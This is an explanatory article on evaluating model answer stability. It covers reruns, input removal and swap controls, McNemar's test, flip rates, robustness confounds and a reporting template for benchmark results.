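When an answer changes from right to wrong, the original right answer could have come from a lucky guess or a fragile skill. Fresh runs on the clean input can distinguish the two. In the blur example with 1,000 questions, 135 answers change from right to wrong, of which 75 were lucky guesses and 60 came from skill. The evaluator asks each of these 135 questions five more times on the clean input and keeps those the model answers correctly at least four times. A question with a success probability of 0.95 passes this test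 98% of the time, and a pure guess passes 1.6% of the time. The test would therefore keep about 59 of the 60 questions answered through skill and about one of the 75 answered by luck.

Partial knowledge makes the test less reliable. If a model can rule out two of four options and guesses between the rest, it has a 50% chance of answering correctly each time and passes the test 19% of the time. Requiring nine right answers out of ten lowers the pass rate to about 1%.

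The evaluator also needs fresh runs on the altered input to measure how far the success probability falls. A pure guess among four options has a success probability of 0.25, so it can fall by at most 0.25. A fall from 0.95 to 0.30 is far too large to be the loss of a guess. A fall from 0.5 to 0.3 could be a weak skill getting weaker, but ten runs per condition are too few to establish that the probability fell at all.

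Shuffling the options can expose a letter preference like the one GPT-5.4 showed on the chemistry questions, which reruns can't do. On yes-or-no questions, the evaluator can instead ask about a second image for which the right answer is the opposite.

### Removing the input

An answer that stays correct at every level of blur may reflect a very robust skill, or it may not depend on the image at all. The basic control is to ask again with the image removed and everything else unchanged.

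In *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search*, Wu, Gao and Yang (2026) tested four models that search the web to answer questions about images. For the 208 answers the models got right, they replaced each image with a white one of the same size and ran the whole search again. Only two answers were still right, and in both cases the text of the question contained enough information. Rerunning the search with the original images would have lost some of the 208 too, but very unlikely 99% of them, so these questions clearly needed their images.

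*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) calls the corresponding problem in text the *question-solvability confound*. It can arise in experiments that give a model a question with a worked solution and then damage the solution. The confound is present if accuracy with the solution exceeds accuracy on the question alone by no more than a small threshold. Right answers after the damage are then not evidence about the solution, because the model could have answered without it. Garcia therefore requires a statistically significant gap between the two accuracies before interpreting the effect of damage.

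Passing this control doesn't show which part of the input the model used. On school maths problems, Qwen 2.5-3B was right 97% of the time with the worked solution and 6% with the question alone. Errors in the first or middle third of the solution made no difference, but errors in the last third, which included the line "The answer is", cut accuracy to 21%. When Garcia deleted that line first, errors in the last third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%, so the model had mostly been copying the stated answer. Removing parts of the input separately can therefore be as informative as removing all of it.

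### Image benchmarks answered without images

On many image benchmarks, models keep much of their accuracy in the removal test. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of the time on six image and video benchmarks. Without the images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy, and they often described details of pictures they had never received. *PathoJev* (2026) reports the same kind of test for two models that answer questions about tissue samples.

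| Model and benchmark | Accuracy with image (%) | Accuracy without image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, MMMU-Pro | 76.0 | 47.9 |
| GPT-5.1, MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5.1, MicroVQA | 61.5 | 43.8 |
| PathoJev-27B, PathVQA | 95.1 | 86.2 |
| PathoJev-9B, PathVQA | 94.6 | 62.1 |
| PathoJev-9B, OmniMedVQA | 75.3 | 39.8 |

The share of accuracy that a model keeps makes the problem look somewhat smaller than it is, because a model that only guesses still gets some answers right. MicroVQA questions have five options, so guessing scores 20% on average. GPT-5.1 kept 71% of its accuracy there, but only 57% of its advantage over guessing.

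The PathVQA rows show that whether a question needs the image depends partly on the model. The two PathoJev models have nearly the same accuracy with images, but without them the smaller model loses 32.5 points and the larger one loses 8.9, so an evaluator has to repeat the control for every model.

Models can find the right answer in the answer options or in the wording of the questions, without using the image. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) found that models scored above chance when they saw only the answer options. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions without the images. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading model they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The benchmark's wording evidently had patterns that a model could learn without seeing an X-ray.

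On *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a set of questions about CT and MRI scans, accuracy fell close to the guessing level when the images were removed. Even so, MedGemma-4B almost always chose "no pathology seen" without a scan, so it was right on nearly all the normal cases. Those answers would look stable under any blur that led the model to the same default answer.

#### Counting the answers that survive

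The four-cell table works for this control too, with "image removed" as the second condition. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 20 models' answers to 2,579 questions from Japanese licensing exams for health professions. On the physicians' exam, 58.2% of results were right both with and without the image, and 10.7% were right only with it. About 84% of the answers that were right with the image therefore stayed right without it. On the nurses' exam, the figures were 20.0% and 30.4%, so only about 40% stayed right. The physicians' questions often include a written case history that reveals the diagnosis, while questions about charts and tables give the figure's topic but not its numbers.

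Hulu-Med 4B scored only 0.3 points higher with images than without, but 16.3% of its results changed when Xun and colleagues removed the images. Guessing could explain these changes, so they aren't evidence that the model used the images on some questions. The model answered less than a third of the questions correctly in every exam, and at that accuracy, guessing again among five options would change more than a quarter of its results.

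Chance also complicates attempts to remove benchmark questions that models can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which eliminated 74% to 77% of three benchmarks. Three models guessing independently would eliminate 49% of five-option questions and 58% of four-option questions. The filter also discards questions that a model can answer both from the text and from the image, so its accuracy on the remaining questions understates its visual skill. On the 240 MicroVQA questions left, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, which is no better than guessing. An evaluator could instead run a model several times without the image and set aside only the questions it reliably answers from the text.

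#### How to word the control

When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it scored lower on all three benchmarks tested than when they removed the image without telling it. An evaluator who announces the missing image will therefore underestimate how many answers don't depend on it.

Models can instead refuse to answer when an input is silently removed. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) found that, without an X-ray, Gemma-4-26B declined every question about whether a finding was present. Given a photograph of a cat, it usually replied, "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". A refusal is the right response here, which is another reason to record missing answers separately from wrong ones.

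### Swapping the input

A weakness of removal is that the result depends on how a model responds when it has nothing to look at. Lotfinia and colleagues found that the three image-using multimodal models in their audit answered "No" whenever they answered at all about a noise image or the cat. The only right answers that stayed the same were therefore those that were already "No", between 25% and 41% of the total. They stayed the same by coincidence, and the model may well have used the real X-ray to reach them originally.

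A swap avoids this problem by giving the model a normal image with different content. Lotfinia and colleagues kept each yes-or-no question and replaced the X-ray with another patient's. In one version, the new patient had the same status for the finding in question, so the answer should stay the same. In the other, the status was the opposite, so the answer should flip. The difference between the two flip rates measures how far the answers follow the finding:

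**image effect = share of right answers that flip after an opposite swap − share that flip after a same-status swap**

| Model | Flips after opposite swap (%) | Flips after same-status swap (%) | Image effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4 | 25.7 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0 | 13.6 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered "Yes" to all 2,548 questions, so it would look perfectly stable in any stability analysis, but its accuracy was only 47.9%. Mistral's answers changed about as often when they should have stayed the same as when they should have flipped. Qwen uses the X-rays, but about half of its answers that were right on the original input stayed the same when the correct answer reversed.

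A model can score well without using the input if all the questions have the same answer. In one part of the test, every finding asked about was present, so answering "Yes" every time would have scored 100%. A text-only model scored 91.8% there, ahead of the models that used the X-rays. Wherever possible, a stability test should include pairs of questions with the same wording but different answers.

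### Does stability predict correctness?

Stable answers are more likely to be right. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) gave models 27 slightly altered copies of each image, for instance shifted by a few pixels, padded, rotated by 30 degrees or overlaid with a short text. They also used ten rewordings of each question and translations into 11 languages. They turned off random word choice in the models and called a question stable only if the answer was the same every time, meaning the entropy of its answers was zero.

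The table covers Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NaturalBench, where its overall accuracy was 78.7%. The last two columns were calculated by subtraction from the published figures. All values are percentages.

| Type of change | Stable questions | Accuracy if stable | Accuracy if unstable | Share of all errors that are stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewordings | 67 | 85 | 66 | 47 |
| Image changes | 71 | 88 | 56 | 40 |
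| Translations | 61 | 87 | 66 | 37 |
| All three | 43 | 91 | 69 | 18 |

The guessing model explains part of this pattern. An AI model that guesses correctly once is unlikely to repeat that answer in 27 new guesses, so the stable group contains fewer lucky guesses. Stability also correlates strongly with the AI model's confidence in its answer (0.76 for image changes), so a stability test may add little when an evaluator can read the answer probabilities.

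Stable wrong answers are the main limit on this method, because someone who checks only the unstable answers will miss them. Under image changes, 12% of the stable answers were wrong, and these errors made up about 40% of the model's total. Most unstable answers were right, so instability is a reason to check an answer rather than reject it.

NaturalBench pairs each question with two images that require different answers, so a model that ignores the image must be wrong on one of the two. Each stable right answer given without using the image is therefore matched by a stable wrong one. Stable wrong answers made up about 8.5% of all questions, so at most about another 8.5% can be stable right answers of this kind, compared with about 62% that were stable and right. Benchmarks without such pairs don't provide a comparable limit.

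Stability also depends on which changes the evaluator includes. Overlaid text such as "Answer Yes" changed GPT-4o's answer at least once on 92% of images, while small shifts did so on 19%. If the overlays were included, almost no question would count as stable for GPT-4o, so the label would be useless for finding its reliable answers.

Smaller models can help predict a larger one's mistakes. Rosenfeld and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict when Gemini 2.0 Flash would be correct, based on the stability of several open models' answers. Gemini was right 82% of the time. When the cut-off was set so that 92% of the selected answers were right, the classifier identified 40% of Gemini's right answers. Selecting answers by Gemini's own confidence identified 21% at the same precision.

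#### Stability inside the model

A model's answer can stay the same while its support weakens, as the option probabilities in BENCH-C showed. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a related weakness in models' internal activity. They varied the wording, format, context and language of 4,411 factual and mathematical questions. For each question, they measured how far the activity just before the answer moved from its position under the original wording. They subtracted the movement common to all questions, such as the general effect of switching to French, then divided the rest by the typical distance between two different questions of the same kind to get the drift. The stability score is roughly 1/(1 + drift), so a score of 0.5 means the question's remaining movement was as large as that typical distance.

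To test the score, Shi and colleagues used only questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form. They calculated stability from some types of variation and measured accuracy on another, held-out type. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on the held-out versions was 83.8% for the more stable questions and 66.3% for the less stable ones. Correct answers therefore differ in how likely they are to persist when the input changes, and the stability score partly predicts which ones will.

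The comparison doesn't show that internal stability causes the answers to last. The original answers came from one run each, so the less stable group probably contains more answers that were right by chance. The score also added little to a classifier that already predicted changed answers from the model, the type of fact and the type of variation. Adding it raised the classifier's chance of ranking a changed answer above an unchanged one by 1.2 percentage points.

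A model can represent a problem in much the same way every time and still be unable to solve it, so a model with very low accuracy can have a higher stability score than a much more accurate one. On the maths questions, Gemma-3-1B was right 2.2% of the time and had a stability score of 0.68, while Qwen2.5-32B was right 75.6% of the time and had a score of 0.57.

### Requiring every answer to be right

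A model with a dependable skill should answer correctly on repeated runs and on closely related questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. Some variants have a different right answer from the original, so they are new questions of the same kind, not just the same question under new conditions.

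The researchers ran every question six times on 18 models. From these runs, they estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but on average they would get all 16 answers right in only 85.8% of families.

Some of this drop is expected, because 16 tries give a model 16 chances to fail. If the top five models' failures had been spread at random, only about 60% of families would have been perfect. The actual figure is higher because failures cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries, and four tries per question raised this only to 97.9%, so nearly all its failures were on questions it got wrong every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest came from questions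 with mixed results.

A perfect record on one question is weak evidence that a model will answer a close variant correctly. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions, and the other three were answered correctly in all six runs. Such failures may reflect a problem with the variant rather than a narrow skill. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which suggests that it was harder for models in general, even though reviewers had found its logic and reference answer sound.

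Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the 85.8% is not an estimate for easy questions in general. Four people tried each original question, and all four were right on only 86 of the 136.

More reasoning made some skills dependable. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its share of perfect families rose from 55.1% to 97.5% in maths and symbol manipulation, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision.

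## Comparing models and reporting the results

Two models can lose the same amount of accuracy for different reasons. Suppose models A and B each answer 100 questions with sharp images and again with blurry ones, and both fall from 70 right answers to 60.

| | Right both times | Lost | Gained | Wrong both times | Loss rate | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 58 | 12 | 2 | 28 | 17% | 7% |
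| Model B | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 43% | 67% |
| Unrelated answers | 42 | 28 | 18 | 12 | 40% | 60% |

The last row shows the average result if a model's success on the blurry images were unrelated to its success on the sharp ones. The model would get 70% × 60%, or 42 questions, right both times. Model B's result is very close to that. Model A got 58 right both times, and the most it could have got is 60, because it got only 60 right on the blurry images.

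### McNemar's test

The statistician Quinn McNemar published the standard test for paired results like these in 1947. It uses only the questions whose result changed. If blur made no difference to accuracy, each changed question would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The test measures how far the split is from even:

**z = (lost − gained) / √(lost + gained)**

For model A this is 10/√14, or 2.67, and for model B it is 10/√50, or 1.41. Only A's fall is significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a value above 1.96. When few questions change, calculating the coin-toss probability exactly is safer. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 is 1.3%, and for 30 to 20 it is 20%.

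Treating the two accuracies as separate samples gives a z of 1.49 for both models and hides the difference between them. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, calculate that this mistake overstates the uncertainty about 2.2 times when accuracy is near 50% and 10% of results change. The correct standard error of the net change, for *n* questions, is:

**√(lost + gained − (lost − gained)²/*n*) / *n***

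The standard error of the fall is 3.6 points for model A and 7.0 for model B. The 95% interval therefore runs from a fall of 17.1 points to a fall of 2.9 for A, and from a fall of 23.7 points to a gain of 3.7 for B.

B's fall is not significant, but this doesn't show that B is more robust than A, because both models fell by 10 points. The difference between the falls is zero, with a margin of about 15 points either way if the two models' changes are unrelated. The models differ clearly in gross change, which is 14 points for A and 50 for B. Higher gross change also means that a test needs more questions. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point fall takes about 110 questions for a model like A and about 390 for a model like B.

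Real models can also change their results on many questions with little or no net change in accuracy. Kübler and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with compressed versions that store some numbers in fewer bits, on about 25,000 questions. One version changed 8.7% of the results without changing accuracy. Another changed 9.0% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, a drop that would occur by chance in about 2 of 100,000 tests. Kübler and colleagues argue that the flip rate has no natural baseline to test against, but their reruns come close to providing one. Rerunning the original model, or changing only its hardware or serving software, changed 1.3% to 2.8% of results. The flip rates of both compressed versions were well above that range.

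With several runs per condition, each question has a success rate instead of a single result, so a permutation test replaces McNemar's test. It randomly swaps the two conditions' scores within each question many times and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one.

An evaluator with several benchmarks can add up their losses and gains and run one test. This works best when the damage is widespread. For damage that may be limited to one benchmark, Kübler and colleagues also test the largest standardised drop against simulated drops. For one compressed version, the combined test gave a P value of 0.21 and the largest-drop test gave 0.014. Adding up losses and gains across conditions isn't valid, because results for the same question under five kinds of blur are not independent.

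### What the two patterns suggest to a developer

Model A lost 12 questions and gained almost none, so its developer can start by reading the lost questions and looking for something they share, such as small print. If chance produces about as many losses as gains, roughly ten of the 12 losses are real. To identify them, the developer would need to run the questions again and check which ones the model usually gets right with sharp images and wrong with blurry ones.

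Rerunning model B on the sharp images is more useful at this stage than reading its 30 lost questions, which would probably be a waste of time. If about 42 of the 100 results change, B may have a success probability of about 0.7 on every question, which blur has lowered to about 0.6. The main problem is then run-to-run variation, and a majority vote over several runs would help more than better image processing.

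If the sharp-image results hardly change on a rerun, B consistently gets one set of questions right with sharp images and a different set right with blurry images. This can happen when a model gives a default answer to images it can't read. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no and "yes" is right for 60 of them. A model that answers "yes" to every blurry image scores 60, and on average it will also have got about 42 of those 60 questions right with sharp images. Rerunning the blurry images wouldn't reveal the default because the answers would stay the same, so the developer also needs to count how often the model gives each answer.

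### Stability rises with accuracy

Models are harder to compare when their baseline accuracies differ. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six benchmarks. They asked each question in 24 ways, varying the wording, the number of worked examples, added meaningless characters and the temperature. A model counted as robust on a question if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. The researchers conclude that robustness comes mostly from mastering a task, so measuring it separately may deserve less attention.

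Much of this correlation follows from how the scores are defined, because a question that a model gets right all 24 times counts towards both accuracy and robustness. In the earlier guessing example, the model that knows 60% of the answers and is right 70% of the time would be robust on 60% of questions. A model that knows 90% would be right 92.5% of the time and robust on 90%. Among models that guess this way, accuracy explains all of the variance in robustness.

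It would also explain all of the variance if the known answers were fragile. Suppose a model answers each question it knows correctly only 98% of the time. Its chance of giving 24 right answers in a row is then 62%, so the two models are robust on only about 37% and 55% of questions, yet the points still lie on a straight line. The share of variance explained therefore can't show whether models are robust on the questions they have mastered.

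Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare their results with a chance baseline. On film reviews, the models were right 95% to 97% of the time and robust on 81% to 94% of questions, while the baseline robustness was 33% to 54%. But the baseline assumes that every question is equally hard for a model. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, and that mix alone is enough to raise consistency far above the baseline.

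The correlation is also stronger because average accuracy varied widely across the benchmarks, from 45% on graduate-level science to 97% on film reviews. Most comparisons between models take place within one benchmark, where the range is much narrower. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but the larger model was robust on 78% of questions and the smaller one on 56%. An evaluator choosing between those two would learn a lot from measuring stability. Zhang and colleagues also found that instability under irrelevant text grew during pretraining while accuracy rose.

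#### Models that are stable because they are wrong

The opposite problem appears at low accuracy, where a model can seem robust because it scores zero on the same questions every time. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also reanalysed a benchmark of questions about tables, in which robustness is higher when a model's score on each question varies less. On the financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest robustness of the 14 models, 0.63, with an accuracy of 0.04. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best accuracy, 0.47, and a robustness of 0.59.

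Splitting the stable questions into "always right" and "always wrong" removes this illusion. To compare models of different accuracy more fairly, an evaluator can also use one set of clean runs to find the questions both models usually get right, then measure each model's losses on those questions with new runs. The result applies only to questions both models can answer, so it should accompany the full four-cell tables, not replace them.

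### Selected and related questions

A set of questions chosen because their answers change can't show how common change is. Sui and colleagues state that they did not design BENCH-C to estimate general capability. Gross change on its 849 questions was 16.9%, but if the other 3,151 candidates never changed, the figure for all 4,000 would be 3.6%. The selection also depends on the three small models used to make it. When Sui and colleagues repeated the whole selection without one of them, 75% to 81% of the 849 questions remained.

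Kübler and colleagues measured how selecting questions affects the flip rate. They ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness, then removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. The flip rate of one compressed version rose from 20.6% to 31.1%, although the model and its answers were the same. The selection is still useful for their purpose, which is to detect a fall in accuracy with fewer questions, because McNemar's test doesn't use unchanged questions and the smaller set kept 86% of the flips. For model A, dropping all 86 unchanged questions would leave z at 2.67 but raise gross change from 14% to 100%.

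Excluding questions after the runs has the same effect. In Cacioli's comparison of two Qwen versions, 28% of all questions changed reliably, or 86% of those left after the exclusions. Both percentages are correct, but readers need the denominators to interpret them.

#### Questions that share a source

McNemar's test also assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose model A's 14 changed questions form seven pairs, where both questions in a pair are about the same photograph and their answers always change together. Then there are only seven independent changes, six losses and one gain, and z drops from 2.67 to 5/√7, or 1.89, which is no longer significant.

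When several questions share a photograph, document or scenario, evaluators usually calculate the interval by resampling those whole sources instead of single questions. Similarly, when an evaluator pools several models' answers to one set of questions, each question should be resampled together with all its answers. In Alam's audit, the difference in instability between flagged and other questions was 16.7 points. Treating every pairing of model and question as independent gave a 95% interval of 12.8 to 21.1 points. Resampling the questions widened it to 9.7 to 24.3 points.

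### Changes in model rankings

Altering prompts can also change how models rank, because an alteration can hurt one model more than another. *Brittlebench* ranked six open models on several benchmarks before and after altering the prompts. A single alteration changed the order in 63% of cases. Putting quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt had the largest effect. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the average correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.63 to 0.67 for these changes. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation had much less effect, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.91.

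The 63% is less dramatic than it sounds, because with six models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking counts as a change and still leaves a correlation of 0.94. Some of the models were only about 2 points apart on the original questions, and each was run once per condition. An unknown share of the swaps would therefore also have happened if the same prompts had been run twice. The correlations below 0.7 are harder to dismiss as noise, because they require larger reorderings.

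The ranking of models by robustness also depends on the alteration. In the worst case of padding around the prompt, averaged over six benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 1.9 points and GPT-5 lost 0.8. In the worst case of rewording, Claude lost 0.4 points and GPT-5 lost 5.7. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026), using tests that account for related questions, also finds that sensitivity depends on the model, the dataset and the type of alteration. A claim that one model is more robust than another should therefore name the alteration.

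*Brittlebench* also gives each model a brittleness score, the share of the variation in its results that occurs within questions instead of between them. If a model answers a question correctly under a share *p* of the conditions and its overall accuracy is *a*, the score is:

**average of *p*(1 − *p*) / (*a*(1 − *a*))**

With the sharp and blurry images as the two conditions, model A scores 15% and model B scores 55%. The published scores were around half for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Because there were no reruns, *Brittlebench* treats these as upper limits on the effect of the prompt. The score also rises with the number of conditions. Even if the alterations had no effect, a model with the same success probability on every question would score 50% on average with two conditions and 95% with 20, so scores from different designs aren't comparable.

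### Are the same questions unstable for every model?

If the same questions were unstable across models, an evaluator could find them once, with a cheap model, and reuse the list. Published results appear to conflict on whether this is so.

| Source | What it compares across models | Result | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gain or loss under irrelevant text | Correlation of 0.00 | 0 |
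| Zhang and colleagues | The 50 most harmed of 500 questions | About 8 shared | 5 |
| Cacioli | Gain or loss between versions, Llama and Qwen | Correlation of 0.11 | 0 |
| Alam | Least stable questions in reruns | 84 matches | 9.4 |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | Stability under small image changes | Correlations of 0.11 to 0.35 | 0 |

The results differ partly because the studies measure different things. Zhang and colleagues and Cacioli correlated signed changes, which are positive for gains and negative for losses. Alam and Rosenfeld and colleagues looked at whether answers change at all. Suppose two models are each right about half the time on the same 100 of 500 questions, and irrelevant text randomly raises or lowers each model's success rate on each of these questions by 0.4. The signed changes would have a correlation of zero, even though the models are unstable on exactly the same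 questions.

This can't be the whole explanation. In that example, the two models would share about 25 of their 50 most harmed questions, but Zhang and colleagues found about 8 on MMLU-Pro. Measurement noise lowers the overlap, but the result still suggests that models share only a small part of their sensitivity to irrelevant text. Noise is unlikely to explain the zero correlation, because the same kind of measurement gave a correlation of 0.37 between types of irrelevant text within one model.

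Shared difficulty accounts for some of the agreement in the other studies. A hard question tends to have a middling success probability in several models, which makes their answers to it unstable. Alam tried to remove this effect by comparing questions of similar difficulty, and the overlap fell from 8.9 to 5.6 times the chance level, but the control is coarse because one difficulty group contained 407 of the 425 questions. Difficulty may also have raised Cacioli's 0.11, since questions that were hard for both older models had more room to improve in both families.

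Defective questions account for about a fifth of the overlap. With all questions included, 23.8% of one model's five least stable questions were among another's ten least stable. That fell to 18.7% after Alam excluded questions flagged for missing evidence or answers that had to be calculated. Shared serving software may explain some of the rest. The overlap was 56.7% among the three models that Alam reached directly through their developer, compared with 15.2% among models reached through a commercial routing service, but three models are too few to confirm this.

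In the visual question study, small models' stability helped predict whether Gemini 2.0 Flash would be correct, as would be expected if the same questions were hard for all the models. The study did not show that Gemini was unstable on the questions where the small models were unstable. Among the small models, the highest correlation in stability was 0.35, between two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. For two models that are each stable on 65% of questions, a correlation of 0.30 means that the second is stable on about 75% of the questions where the first is stable and 45% of those where it isn't. That is useful for deciding which questions to rerun first, but too weak to replace testing the second model.

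Sensitivity can also be almost entirely specific to one model. *Selective Perturbations as a Diagnostic for Benchmark-Based LLM Comparisons* describes a search for small wording changes that mislead one model but not others. The changes cut the target models' accuracy by 38 to 44 points, while models not used in the search lost at most 10. Because the search looked for selective changes, the results show that such changes exist, but not that they are typical.

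An evaluator with several models can test these explanations by correlating the signed and absolute changes across models, within groups of questions of similar difficulty. If a question is unstable for most models, it makes sense to check it first for missing evidence or ambiguous wording, while instability in only one model is more likely caused by that model.

### A reporting template

A reader should be able to recalculate the main result and judge how much of it is chance. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) makes this possible for its prompt comparisons. For example, it reports that Claude Fable 5.1 rejected 18 of 20 flawed cases with a different prompt, instead of 15. The model rejected four cases that it had missed with the other prompt, and missed one that it had rejected. The paper gives the difference as 15 percentage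 points, with a 95% interval from −7 to +37 and a P value of 0.38, which rises to 1 after Holm's correction for the study's 40 tests.

The measured effect of an input change should be reported alongside the variation between repeated runs on the same input. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna's score had a standard deviation of 0.008 across different prompts and 0.009 across repeated runs of the same prompt. Without the second figure, the first would look like a small prompt effect.

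Results for the worst category need care because the smallest categories vary most by chance. In Alam's data, the median model's worst category looked 2.6 times as unstable as its average. But when Alam compared the low end of each category's interval with the high end of the average's, no model's worst category stood out. Alam recommends never reporting a worst category with fewer than five tasks.

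The right-hand column fills in the template for model A, with invented details.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version, date, settings, tools and serving software | Model A, version 2, temperature 0.7, no tools, all runs on one day |
| Questions | Number, source, method of selection and any shared sources | 100 drawn at random, each about a different photograph |
| Conditions | Every alteration and level, and the check that questions stay answerable | Sharp, and one level of blur; two people checked each image |
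| Reruns | Runs per question and condition, and which runs each result uses | 10 per condition; the four cells use the first run of each |
| Scoring and class rule | Treatment of missing answers, and the exact rule for each class | No answer counts separately; "reliably lost" means at least 8 of 10 right when sharp and at most 2 of 10 when blurry |
| Four cells | Counts for each model and condition | 58 kept, 12 lost, 2 gained, 28 wrong both times |
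| Noise floor | Gross change between reruns of the same condition | 4 of 100 when sharp, 5 of 100 when blurry |
| Net change | Difference, interval, test and number of tests | −10 points, 95% interval −17.1 to −2.9, exact McNemar P = 0.013, one test |
| Excluded questions | Number, reasons, and results with and without them | 6 of the original 106, because the blur hid the answer; net change with them, −12 of 106 |
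| Data | Every answer and score, by question, condition and run | Public file with 2,120 answers |

The last row takes little extra work. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) comes with per-question scores for all 19 models tested, so anyone can recalculate its tables without running a model.
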